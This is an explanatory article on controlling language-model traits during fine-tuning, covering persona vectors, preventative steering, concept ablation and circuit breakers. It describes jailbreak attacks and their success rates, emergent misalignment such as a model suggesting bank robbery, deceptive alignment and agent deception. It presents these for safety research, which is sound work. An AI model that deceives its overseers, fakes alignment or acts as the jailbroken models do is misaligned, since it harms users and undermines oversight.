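# Steering internal representations during fine-tuning to control learned traits

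## How training can act on a model's internals

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the model on a very large body of text, then adapt it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning turns a general text predictor into a chat assistant or a coding tool. It also shapes the assistant's character, including how readily it flatters and whether it helps with a request for a weapon. Developers intend some of these traits, but others are unintended effects of the training data.

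Most methods for controlling a model's traits work on text, either by having people or other models judge its answers or by cleaning the training examples. Newer methods act on the numbers the model computes internally as it processes and generates text. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) puts these numbers into the training objective to stop a model partway through a harmful answer. In July 2025, *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues) proposed preventative steering, which adds the internal pattern of an unwanted trait during training and removes it afterward. The same month, Casademunt and colleagues published concept ablation fine-tuning, which deletes a chosen internal pattern during training.

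### What fine-tuning changes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A fine-tuning dataset usually pairs prompts with answers, and training grades the model on the probability it gave to each token of the recorded answer:

loss = −log p(next token | everything before it)

The total loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the tokens. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

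The gradient has one entry per weight, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch of examples. The computer calculates the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the network, from the last layer to the first. A developer can edit the gradient during this backward pass.

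This loss has no term for character, so training makes the recorded tokens more probable whether the answer is cruel or kind. Many different changes to the weights may do that about equally well on the training examples but produce quite different behaviour elsewhere. For example, if the training examples are rude answers to questions about cooking, the loss does not determine whether the model becomes rude only about cooking or rude in general.

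Updating every weight of a large model is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper route, low-rank adaptation, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) still describes as commonly used. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, and the constant α scales the update. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when fine-tuning begins. Training then changes only A and B. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, training adjusts about 520,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the stored result of a fine-tuning run from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, using rank 4 and adapting only two of the matrix types in each layer.

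Zou and colleagues trained their circuit breakers through LoRA adapters. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) also used LoRA for preventative steering in *Shifting the Gradient*. They trained rank-64 adapters on every linear module of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, for three passes over the data. One such run, on 4,681 examples, takes about 15 minutes on a single GPU. The trainable parts are much alike, so the methods differ mainly in what drives the update. Because both methods rely on LoRA, their results may not fully carry over to training that updates every weight.

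### Activations and the residual stream

Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. In GPT-3, each list has 12,288 entries. Activations change with every token, while the model's weights stay fixed during use.

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, keeps one running list per token and lets each layer add to it. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write the update at layer k as two additions:

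x′ = x(k) + Attention(Norm(x(k)))

x(k+1) = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the MLP (a small feed-forward network) transforms each token's list separately. Norm rescales the numbers before each of these steps. Researchers call the running list the residual stream. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a vector added at layer 20 becomes part of the input to every later layer, mixed with everything else.

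A list of d numbers is also a point in a space with d dimensions, and moving that point in some direction may change what the model writes. Nguyen and colleagues present the hypothesis that behaviours and concepts line up with roughly orthogonal directions. The hypothesis may well be only approximately true, but it is useful because researchers can test it by pushing the activation along a candidate direction and reading the output.

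### How to compute a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait. Grant and colleagues follow the procedure of Chen and colleagues, and for the trait "evil" it runs like this:

1. Write questions that give the trait room to show.
2. Have the model answer each question under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that begins "You are an evil assistant", and again under "You are a helpful assistant".
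3. Have a second model, the judge, score both answers for evil from 0 to 100. Keep the pair only if the first answer scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50.
4. Record the model's activations on the answers that remain, and average them over the tokens of each answer, leaving out the prompt.
5. At each layer, average over the evil answers, average over the others, and subtract:

v = mean(trait answers) − mean(opposite answers)

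Suppose each of the model's activations had only two numbers. One evil answer has two tokens, with activations (3, 8) and (5, 6), which average to (4, 7). Another evil answer averages to (6, 5), so the mean for the evil answers is (5, 6). Two harmless answers have averages of (1, 3) and (3, 1), so their mean is (2, 2). The persona vector is (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4), and its length is 5.

Details vary between laboratories. Grant and colleagues contrast the trait with a neutral assistant, whereas *Persona Matters* (2026) contrasts it with an instruction to show the opposite, across 20 questions. *Persona Matters* also discards answers that the judge finds incoherent. Researchers choose the layer by trial. *Persona Matters* uses one at about half the model's depth. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) computes a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B at layer 20 of 28, because the effects there were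 stable.

The subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two sets of answers, including unintended differences. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example pair for formality in which one request is to draft a professional email about quarterly performance and the other is to text a friend about the quarter. These requests also differ in audience and medium. Larger and more varied sets of questions average out some of these differences, but they cannot remove one that is present in every pair. In the recipe above, all the evil answers come from a model instructed to be evil, so the vector may partly encode playing a villain on request.

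The extraction method can fail when a model refuses to express the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but the model refused to write the evil answers needed for the subtraction. They had to take the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the same model.

### Steering a finished model

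The simplest use of a persona vector involves no training. Inference-time steering adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the finished model is in use:

h → h + αv

Here h is the activation and α is the steering coefficient (unrelated to LoRA's α). In the two-number model, if a token's activation is (2, 1), α = 0.5 moves it to (3.5, 3), towards the evil answers, and α = −0.5 moves it to (0.5, −1), away from them. When v is a raw difference of means, α = 1 moves the average harmless activation, (2, 2), exactly onto the average evil one, (5, 6), and α = 2 moves it twice as far.

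*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning across 50 behaviours. Zeng and colleagues steered 53 traits in two models, with coefficients up to 2.5, and the effect varied by trait and model. In Qwen3-8B, 16 of 19 general personality and style traits started low or moderate and rose by at least 10 points on the judge's scale. Only 7 of the 19 did so in gpt-oss-20b. Traits that both models already show without steering, such as "goal-oriented" and "resourceful", hardly moved. How much a persona vector changes a trait depends on how earlier training shaped that trait.

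Steering against a trait at inference time also leaves the weights unchanged, so whoever runs the model has to keep subtracting the vector at every token to suppress what the model learned in fine-tuning. This is one reason to intervene during training instead.

### Emergent misalignment

Another reason comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that contained security holes and did not warn the user. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but its behaviour also changed on subjects unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour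 that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

The control conditions are what make the finding hard to dismiss. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did insecure code that the user had asked for in an educational setting. The second control used the same kind of flawed code with a different apparent reason for writing it. (Dubiński and colleagues later found that the educational version does leave some misalignment in GPT-4.1, which appears when a prompt resembles the training prompts.)

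In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions in each field, with correct and incorrect answers to each question. Training on incorrect answers produced broad misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the data.

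Screening for harmful examples can miss data that causes emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports some emergent misalignment after training on answers that merely expressed odd tastes in art and music. The paper describes the general task as selective learning, which means acquiring useful behaviour from a dataset without its side effects. Its example is a dataset of mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A developer might want the model to learn only the capitals, but ordinary fine-tuning teaches both habits.

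Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, each with its own direction. They searched about 2.1 million features for those whose activity rose most after bad fine-tuning, and named one of these the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed them. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation. They suggest that much of the unwanted generalisation depends on a direction that existed before fine-tuning, which the methods below could target.

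### Where a developer can intervene

In each training step, the model computes activations and probabilities in a forward pass, a loss function scores the result, and a backward pass computes the gradient. The methods differ in which of these parts they alter and in what the loss scores.

| Method | What the developer alters | What the loss scores |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | The loss | Activations, against those of the original model |
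| Preventative steering | The forward pass, by adding a vector | Next-token predictions, with the vector present |
| Concept ablation | The forward pass, by deleting a direction | Next-token predictions, with the direction missing |
| Gradient editing | The backward pass | Next-token predictions, before the edit |

Circuit breaking is a fine-tuning method whose loss depends on the model's internal activations, not on which tokens it predicts. Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and run the same text through both. On harmful text, the loss falls as the new model's activations differ more in direction from the copy's. On ordinary text, the loss rises with any difference between the two. Someone still has to judge which texts belong in each set. Zou and colleagues argue for this method as a defence against attacks. Training on outputs, such as reinforcement learning from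 human ratings, teaches a model to refuse, but a clever prompt can get round the refusal. They argue that an attacker can vary the prompt endlessly, but the internal states that produce the harmful answer should be much the same each time.

Preventative steering leaves the loss alone. During fine-tuning the developer adds the persona vector of the unwanted trait at a chosen layer,

h → h + εv

and trains on the text as usual. Here ε is again a steering coefficient. Grant and colleagues use ε = 2 at layer 20 and hold the vector fixed, so only the adapters learn. When training ends they remove the vector. No part of the loss measures the activations or rates the answers for evil. The intervention changes the conditions under which the model makes its predictions, and the gradient follows from that.

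Adding the evil vector during training can seem backwards, since the goal is to prevent the trait. In a simplified example using the two-number model, suppose that fitting the evil training answers requires an activation near (5, 6) and the model's own is (2, 2). Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss by changing the weights until they supply the missing (3, 4). If the vector supplies it instead, the weights don't need to change. At ε = 2 the activation overshoots to (8, 10), and the loss falls when the weights change in the opposite direction. Real networks are more complicated, and Grant and colleagues show that this opposing change accounts for only part of the protection. Inoculation prompting, the method of Tan and colleagues, applies a similar logic in plain text by adding an instruction that asks for the trait during training and leaving it out afterwards.

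Concept ablation deletes where preventative steering adds. With u for the direction scaled to length 1, the operation is

h → h − (u·h)u

In the running example, u is (0.6, 0.8). The activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 along u, and subtracting 2u leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. Later layers must then make their predictions without that component. The deletion also affects learning, because changes along u no longer affect the loss through this point, so the gradient passed back through it has no component along u either.

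A developer can also edit the gradient without changing the forward pass. Suppose that, for some token, the training step would push the activation along (1, 2). This push has a component of 2.2 along u, so it strengthens the trait. Removing that component leaves (−0.32, 0.24). Reversing it is a harsher edit, which gives (−1.64, −1.52) and makes training push against the trait regardless of the text. Grant and colleagues applied such edits at every layer and token to study how preventative steering works. They did not intend them as a method for general use, partly because forcing the component's sign for more than one pass through the data wrecked the model's coherence.

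### Behaviour, disposition and motivation

When a study reports that one of these methods "prevents a trait", the claim can have several strengths.

The weakest claim concerns behaviour, meaning what the model writes in a particular test. Grant and colleagues ask 20 open-ended questions, sample 10 answers to each, and average a judge model's 0-to-100 ratings into a trait expression score. Work on circuit breakers mostly uses an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, usually under attack. Both are averages over a chosen set of prompts, so a trait score of 33 could mean that a third of the answers are vicious or that all of them are slightly nasty.

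A disposition is a pattern of behaviour across many situations, including ones that a test leaves out. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but when the remark mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. An evaluator who used only the first remark would have described the model's behaviour accurately but missed the disposition.

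A motivation is an outcome the system is trying to bring about, and would pursue by other means if circumstances changed. It need not involve feelings. Two assistants might both avoid flattery in every case tested, one because training weakened a habit of praise, the other because it is trying to leave the user with accurate beliefs. If staying silent would mislead the user, the second would volunteer an unwelcome fact, while the first would have no particular tendency to. A more worrying case is what alignment researchers call deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because that is the surest way to avoid being modified, then pursues something else once in use. Such a model could get the same low trait score as an honest one.

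## Circuit breakers: training on representations of harmful output

Zou and colleagues presented circuit breakers at NeurIPS 2024. As of 2026, researchers mostly use the method as a baseline for newer defences, some of which also train on the model's activations for harmful and ordinary text.

### Representation engineering and unlearning

Circuit breakers grew out of representation engineering, which *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) applied to honesty, power-seeking and harmful answers. A survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the approach into two steps. Representation reading finds the pattern of activity that goes with a concept by comparing inputs that differ in that concept. Representation control changes the pattern to steer the model. Computing a persona vector is an example of reading, and adding it to the residual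 stream is an example of control. Zou, Phan and colleagues also trained models with a loss on their activations, an idea that circuit breakers develop.

The other ancestor is a method for making a model forget. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. With a group of experts they assembled 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They then developed RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which lowers a model's score on such questions by fine-tuning it with two losses:

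forget loss = |h − c·u|², on hazardous text

retain loss = |h − h₀|², on ordinary text

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer of the model being trained, and h₀ is the activation of a frozen copy on the same token. The target has a fixed random direction, given by the unit vector u, and a length set by c. The forget loss pulls the activation for every hazardous token towards this target, a long, meaningless vector that later layers have trouble processing. The retain loss keeps activations on ordinary text, here Wikipedia articles, close to h₀.

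On Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, RMU cut the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to recover the answers from inside the model. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that RMU does more than stop the model from outputting the answers. However, RMU changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". RMU also removed too much, sharply lowering scores on introductory virology and computer security, because training with the Wikipedia text could not separate harmless knowledge in those fields from hazardous knowledge.

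RMU is hard to tune. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) searched over its settings and found that most combinations either left the model unaffected or seriously damaged its general ability. Later variants mostly change the target. Adaptive RMU, for example, scales the random vector to the length of the original activation (*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, 2025). *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that a random push fails to account for which features carry the hazardous knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower hazardous-knowledge scores than RMU on two small models, with slightly higher MMLU scores, so RMU is no longer the best method on the benchmark it was introduced with.

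### How representation rerouting works

Zou and colleagues kept the two-part loss but applied it to behaviour instead of knowledge. Their main method, representation rerouting, compares the frozen copy of the model with the copy that has LoRA adapters, using two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers that an uncensored language model wrote. The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before, including ordinary conversations and questions that sound dangerous but are harmless.

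Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the two models Zou and colleagues trained, already refuses most harmful requests. If the model is about to refuse a harmful request, the rerouting loss disrupts the refusal. They therefore added examples of refusals to the retain set. They also added harmful answers, without the requests, to the circuit breaker set, which puts the model in roughly the state it would be in after an attacker bypassed its refusal.

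Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch from each set.
2. Run both copies on both batches and record their activations at layers 10 and 20.
3. On the harmful batch, compute the cosine between the two copies' activations, and replace any negative value with zero.
4. On the retain batch, compute the distance between the two copies' activations.
5. Add the two losses with the current weights, and update the adapters to lower the total.

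In symbols, with h₀ for the frozen copy and h for the trained one:

rerouting loss = max(0, h·h₀ / (|h||h₀|))

retain loss = |h − h₀|

total = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The constant α sets the overall strength, t is the current step and T is the last step. The two weights start at (α, 0) and end at (α/2, α/2), so training initially focuses on disrupting the harmful activations and gradually puts more weight on preserving the ordinary ones.

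Suppose again that activations have only two numbers. On a harmful token, the frozen copy gives (3, 4). Before training, the adapted copy gives the same, and the rerouting loss is 1. Partway through training, it gives (5, 0). The dot product of the two activations is 3×5 + 4×0 = 15 and both have length 5, so the loss is 15/(5×5) = 0.6. If training then moves the adapted copy's activation to (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0 and the loss is zero. The loss would also be zero at (−3, −4), the exact opposite of the frozen copy's activation, because the cut-off keeps the loss from falling any further once the two activations are at a right angle.

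On an ordinary token, the frozen copy might give (2, 1) and the adapted copy, having drifted, (2.3, 1.4). The difference is (0.3, 0.4), so the retain loss is 0.5. With α = 10, halfway through training, the weights are 7.5 on the harmful token's loss and 2.5 on the retain loss. If the harmful token is at (5, 0), its loss is 0.6 and the total is 7.5×0.6 + 2.5×0.5 = 5.75. At the last step both weights are 5, so the same activations would give 5×0.6 + 5×0.5 = 5.5, nearly half of it from drift on ordinary text.

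The rerouting loss penalizes activations that still point in their original direction, but it doesn't specify a new one. With two numbers, only one line is at right angles to (3, 4), but with 4,096 numbers there are 4,095 independent directions at right angles to any given one. The loss also ignores length, so (40, −30) counts the same as (4, −3), and activations in the trained models often become much longer. This may be why a model tends to produce gibberish rather than a polite refusal when a circuit breaker triggers. Zou and colleagues mention steering the activation towards refusal, or towards the token that ends an answer, as options for future work.

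Training took only 150 steps with batches of 16 examples, or about 20 minutes on one GPU. It used α = 10 for Llama-3 and α = 5 for Mistral-7B.

### Results on text, images and agents

Zou and colleagues tested both models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. They did not train on any attacks, but they chose their settings using attack cases from the benchmark's validation set. The table gives the attack success rate in percent for some of the ten conditions.

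| Condition | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| The attacker writes the start of the model's answer | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| A search finds a string of tokens to add to the request | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| A second language model rewords the request | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
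| The attacker alters the model's input numbers directly | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of all ten | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The second row fits the design best. Refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins, so an attacker who supplies the beginning gets past it, while a circuit breaker can still act on everything that follows. Rewording the request was the most effective attack on the rerouted Mistral, possibly because a request that is indirect enough produces an answer that looks less like the harmful text in the training set.

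Capability scores hardly changed. On MT-Bench, which rates answers in conversation, Mistral went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama-3 from 8.05 to 8.00. Zou and colleagues also tested a Mistral model that other researchers had trained against the token-search attack. It withstood that attack slightly better than the rerouted model did (7.8% against 11.2%), but it was much less protected against the other attacks, with an average of 31.7% over all ten conditions. Its MT-Bench score was only 6.00. Another Llama-3 model, Cygnet, averaged 0.8%, but it combined circuit breakers with other control methods, so this result can't be credited to rerouting alone.

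Replication results for capability are somewhat mixed. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested the Llama-3 checkpoint that Zou and colleagues released and found that it scored 0.76 higher on MT-Bench than the original model, which is unexpected after safety training. When the same study retrained the model using the published recipe, the score fell by 0.18. The study did not investigate the cause. The 0.18 drop is probably the better guide to the method's effect on capability, and it is still small.

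The recipe also needs adjusting for other models. *HARC* (2026) found that the Llama-3 settings barely protected Qwen-2.5-7B, and raised α from 10 to 32, the number of steps from 150 to 500 and the batch size from 16 to 64. *BarrierSteer* (2026) trained its circuit-breaker baseline on layer 20 alone, with a batch size of 8. Recent comparisons therefore use the name "circuit breakers" for rather different training runs, and a baseline that performs poorly may have been poorly tuned.

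Zou and colleagues also applied circuit breakers to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They trained its language part and left the image encoder unchanged. They tested the model on 133 harmful pairs of image and text, with and without an attack that alters the image's pixels to draw out a compliant answer. Circuit breakers reduced compliance under attack from 91.0% to 14.3%. When the original model was instead given a prompt to refuse unsafe questions, it complied with 12.0% of requests without the attack and 96.2% with it.

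The test for agents used 100 requests for harmful actions through software tools, such as emailing someone a convincing notice of a fake lottery win. Llama-3 made the harmful call in 58% of cases, and in 82% when the test forced its answer to begin with the tool's name. After rerouting on examples of harmful tool use, the rates fell to 8% and 14%, while the score on a standard test of tool use rose from 74.8 to 76.0. The harm in these cases comes from the action, such as sending the email, but the model has to write the message and the call as text, and the circuit breaker acts on that text.

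Zou and colleagues limit their claims to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce for any user. The method does not defend against attacks that make a vision model mislabel a photograph, because no label is harmful in itself. Later studies found that determined attackers can reduce the protection.

### How much depends on the data and the loss

To test whether protection against one kind of harm extends to others, Zou and colleagues divided the circuit breaker set into six categories of harm, trained a model on each and tested every model on all six. Each Llama-3 model resisted attacks well in the category it was trained on. In other categories, protection depended on how similar they were to the training category, and training on broad categories such as illegal activities transferred better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. Mistral's protection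 transferred more evenly. At least in Llama-3, training on one kind of harm did not produce general protection against harmful output, and the protection was roughly limited to the kinds of text in the training set.

The changes for Llama-3's refusals also affected robustness. Training without the harmful answers that get past refusal raised the average attack success rate over six conditions from 2.5% to 5.8%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set, the data used to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, lowered the rate from 2.5% to 0.6% but also reduced capability.

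They also tried other losses. On Llama-3, neither RMU's loss nor a version with a random target centred on zero converged. A version that drew a new random vector with only positive entries at each step did converge, but left attack success at 9.7%, against 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral, RMU's loss gave lower attack success than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%), but it also lowered the MT-Bench score to 7.1, compared with 7.5. The cosine loss is therefore preferable mainly because it is stable and does less damage. RMU is sensitive to its settings, so its failure on Llama-3 may be due to tuning.

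### What happens inside the model

The loss acts on activations, so researchers can check its effect on them directly. Zou and colleagues gave the trained Llama-3 the opening words of instructions for making an illegal drug, as if it had already begun to comply, and compared its activations with the original model's, token by token. Little had changed at layer 5, but from layer 10 onwards the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations fell steeply while the model was still reading the opening. When they ran the same test on Mistral with the drug's name disguised, the disruption came later, and the model began to continue the instructions before it produced meaningless text. Zou and colleagues describe this second pattern as common under attack.

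These measurements are good evidence that rerouting disrupts the intended processing. They also suggest that the model still recognises harmful text. The adapters have to leave the processing of ordinary text intact, so something in the network must still distinguish harmful text from ordinary text before the disruption can happen. Training has changed the computation that follows this recognition.

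### Comparison with a probe

A simpler defence leaves the model unchanged, monitors its activations and stops it when they look harmful. Zou and colleagues built this as a baseline called harmfulness probing. They trained a classifier on activations from the same two datasets. If the classifier flagged any token, the system replaced the whole answer with a refusal. They set the classifier's threshold so that the system refused harmless requests about as often as the rerouted model did.

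Both kinds of probe greatly reduced attack success, though on average by less than rerouting did. Over five conditions, the average attack success rate on Mistral was 80.6% with no defence, 19.0% with a linear probe, 14.3% with a small neural network as the probe and 11.2% with rerouting. On Llama-3 the corresponding figures were 32.6%, 9.0%, 6.8% and 3.1%. The neural-network probe beat rerouting in two of the five conditions on Mistral. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, since the attackers didn't know about them and didn't try to fool them.

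The probe baseline achieves most of the reduction in attack success that rerouting does, without changing the model. If the model were trying to help an attacker, it would keep trying, and the probe would cut it off. A low attack success rate is therefore compatible with a model whose aims haven't changed.

Unlike a probe, rerouting changes the model's weights, but the training still doesn't select for aims, because the loss depends on which text the model is processing. A well-meaning model tricked into writing a dangerous recipe would trip the circuit breaker, while a model with harmful aims that wrote only innocuous sentences would not. The rerouted model also often starts to comply and then breaks down, which suggests that its aims haven't changed. A person who had come to care about not causing harm would decline or offer something safer.

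### Newer variants

Several later methods also specify what the activations should move towards. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) introduced RepBend, which pushes activations away from those the model has on unsafe text and towards those it has on safe text. *RefusalGuard* (2026) uses both RepBend and circuit breakers as baselines. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) deals with models whose safety has weakened, for example after training in long chains of reasoning. Its method prunes the model's most active abilities to look for the remaining safety features, then trains the activations to move towards those features. This assumes that the model still has safety features to restore, an assumption that rerouting does not need.

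Others dispute where to intervene. *TraceRouter* (2026) tries to cut the paths along which harmful information travels to the output. Its successor, *TraceRouter++* (2026), argues that this information spreads over many paths, so blocking it in any one place leaves others open. It proposes redirecting the flow gently across all of them, partly to preserve the model's other abilities. If this is right, it weakens the assumption behind circuit breakers that a harmful answer has to pass through much the same internal states each time.

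### From harmful text to dispositions

Zou and colleagues suggested that circuit breakers might also reduce power-seeking or dishonesty, and that this might only require changing the circuit breaker set. No published study appears to have applied rerouting itself to power-seeking.

Choosing the set is harder than the suggestion implies. A reader can usually recognise instructions for a weapon from the text alone, but power-seeking may look like a polite request for administrator access, which is harmless if the task requires it. A false sentence is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. A circuit breaker set made of access requests or false statements would teach the model to break down on those kinds of text, but the model might still seek power or lie using different wording. Training on the disposition would require examples that share the motive but differ in wording, and a retain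 set that uses the same wording with a different motive.

The closest attempt that uses a loss on activations is *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). It assumes that deception requires a model to represent itself and others differently. Training runs the model on pairs of matching prompts, one referring to the model itself and the other to someone else, and reduces the difference between their activations. The study fine-tuned three models this way and measured how often they deceived in a written scenario. The method targets a supposed cause of deception, so its training pairs, unlike a circuit breaker set, need not contain deceptive text. It can address that cause only if the assumption is correct, and a lower rate of deception in one scenario would be only weak evidence for that.

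Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, worked on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. They took a question the model answers properly and added a distraction, such as a remark that the user prefers a wrong answer. Their loss is the squared distance between the model's activations on the altered prompt and the original model's activations on the clean one, measured over the final tokens that the two prompts share. It resembles the retain loss of a circuit breaker, except that the two copies of the model read different prompts.

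In a preliminary test of the idea, Irpan and colleagues overwrote the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with those from the clean prompt, and the share of answers that avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%. Overwriting only layer 20 gave 65%, which suggests that the user's opinion influences the answer through many layers. They then compared training on activations with training on text, in which the model learns to give its clean-prompt answer to the altered prompt. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks that disguise a harmful request succeeded 5.7% of the time on average after training on text and 38.1% after training on activations. But the text-trained model also answered fewer harmless requests that look dangerous, 75.5% compared with 88.3% for the activation-trained model. Irpan and colleagues write that they had wrongly expected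 training on activations to be either too difficult or clearly superior.

Their measurements while training Gemma 3 4B are more informative about what the model learned. Training on text moved the activations on the two prompts further apart, even as the answers became more consistent. Training on activations brought the two sets closer together but barely reduced the loss on text. Similar reductions in sycophancy can come from different internal changes, so a sycophancy score alone would not show which change occurred.

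*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) returns to intervening while the model is in use. A detector reads the agent's activations before the agent makes a decision, and the system steers the agent towards honesty only if the detector predicts deception. In a test set where half the runs were dishonest without steering, honesty peaked at a steering coefficient of 2.0. At 2.5, dishonesty fell further, but more runs ended in invalid output. The study labelled its training examples by what the agent did, so, as the paper notes, the detector predicts deceptive behaviour and gives no direct evidence of an intention to deceive. The same limitation would apply to a circuit breaker trained on those labels.

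Ordinary training can greatly change a model's behaviour without removing the circuit behind it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examined twelve open-weight models and found that agreeing with a user's false claim and lying outright depend on the same small set of attention heads, the separate units within a model's attention layers. Between the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, further training by the developer cut sycophantic behaviour roughly tenfold, but the shared circuit remained, and deleting its direction from the activations had a larger effect than before. The newer model used the circuit less often in ordinary conversation, but anyone with access to its weights could still activate it.

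## Preventative steering: experiments on whether the trait is learned

Preventative steering intervenes during fine-tuning to keep the model from acquiring an unwanted trait, whereas a circuit breaker disrupts harmful text as the model writes it. Experiments on preventative steering also have to check that the model learned the rest of what the dataset teaches. Riché, Tan and colleagues point out in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) that a learning rate of zero would keep the model from learning any unwanted trait, but also from learning anything else.

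### The procedure

In most experiments, researchers fine-tune the model with the persona vector added at one layer or all layers, then remove the vector. They score the finished model on the trait, on the task the dataset teaches, and on general knowledge, often with MMLU. They repeat this with several steering coefficients, including zero, which is ordinary fine-tuning.

Preventative steering needs little extra compute. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) puts extracting a vector at less than one GPU-hour for the models tested, and a developer can reuse the vector in later runs.

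Steering at every layer can be much stronger than steering at one layer with the same coefficient, because the additions add up in the residual stream. In the two-number example, adding the persona vector (3, 4) at three layers in a row shifts the activation by (9, 12), not counting any resulting changes in the layers' own outputs. A coefficient of 1.25 at every layer may therefore be a larger intervention than a coefficient of 3 at one layer.

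Steering during fine-tuning on data that don't show the trait can help explain why the method works. If the vector only removes the need to learn the trait, the trait should stay at its original level. If the weights also shift away from the trait to compensate for the vector, as Kaczér and colleagues describe, the trait should fall below that level.

### Learning new facts

In September 2025, members of the group that proposed preventative steering published two further tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both added the vector at every layer.

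The first experiment was about teaching a model new facts, which is a common reason to fine-tune. For a model, a true fact it has never seen is much like an invented one, because its earlier training gives little support to either. Fine-tuning on new facts might teach only those facts, or it might also make the model more likely to hallucinate, which means presenting made-up information as true.

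The researchers had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 facts about events after December 2023 and rephrase each as 20 question-and-answer conversations, giving 20,000 training examples. They tested each fact with a new phrasing. They measured hallucination with a trait expression score on questions unrelated to the new facts.

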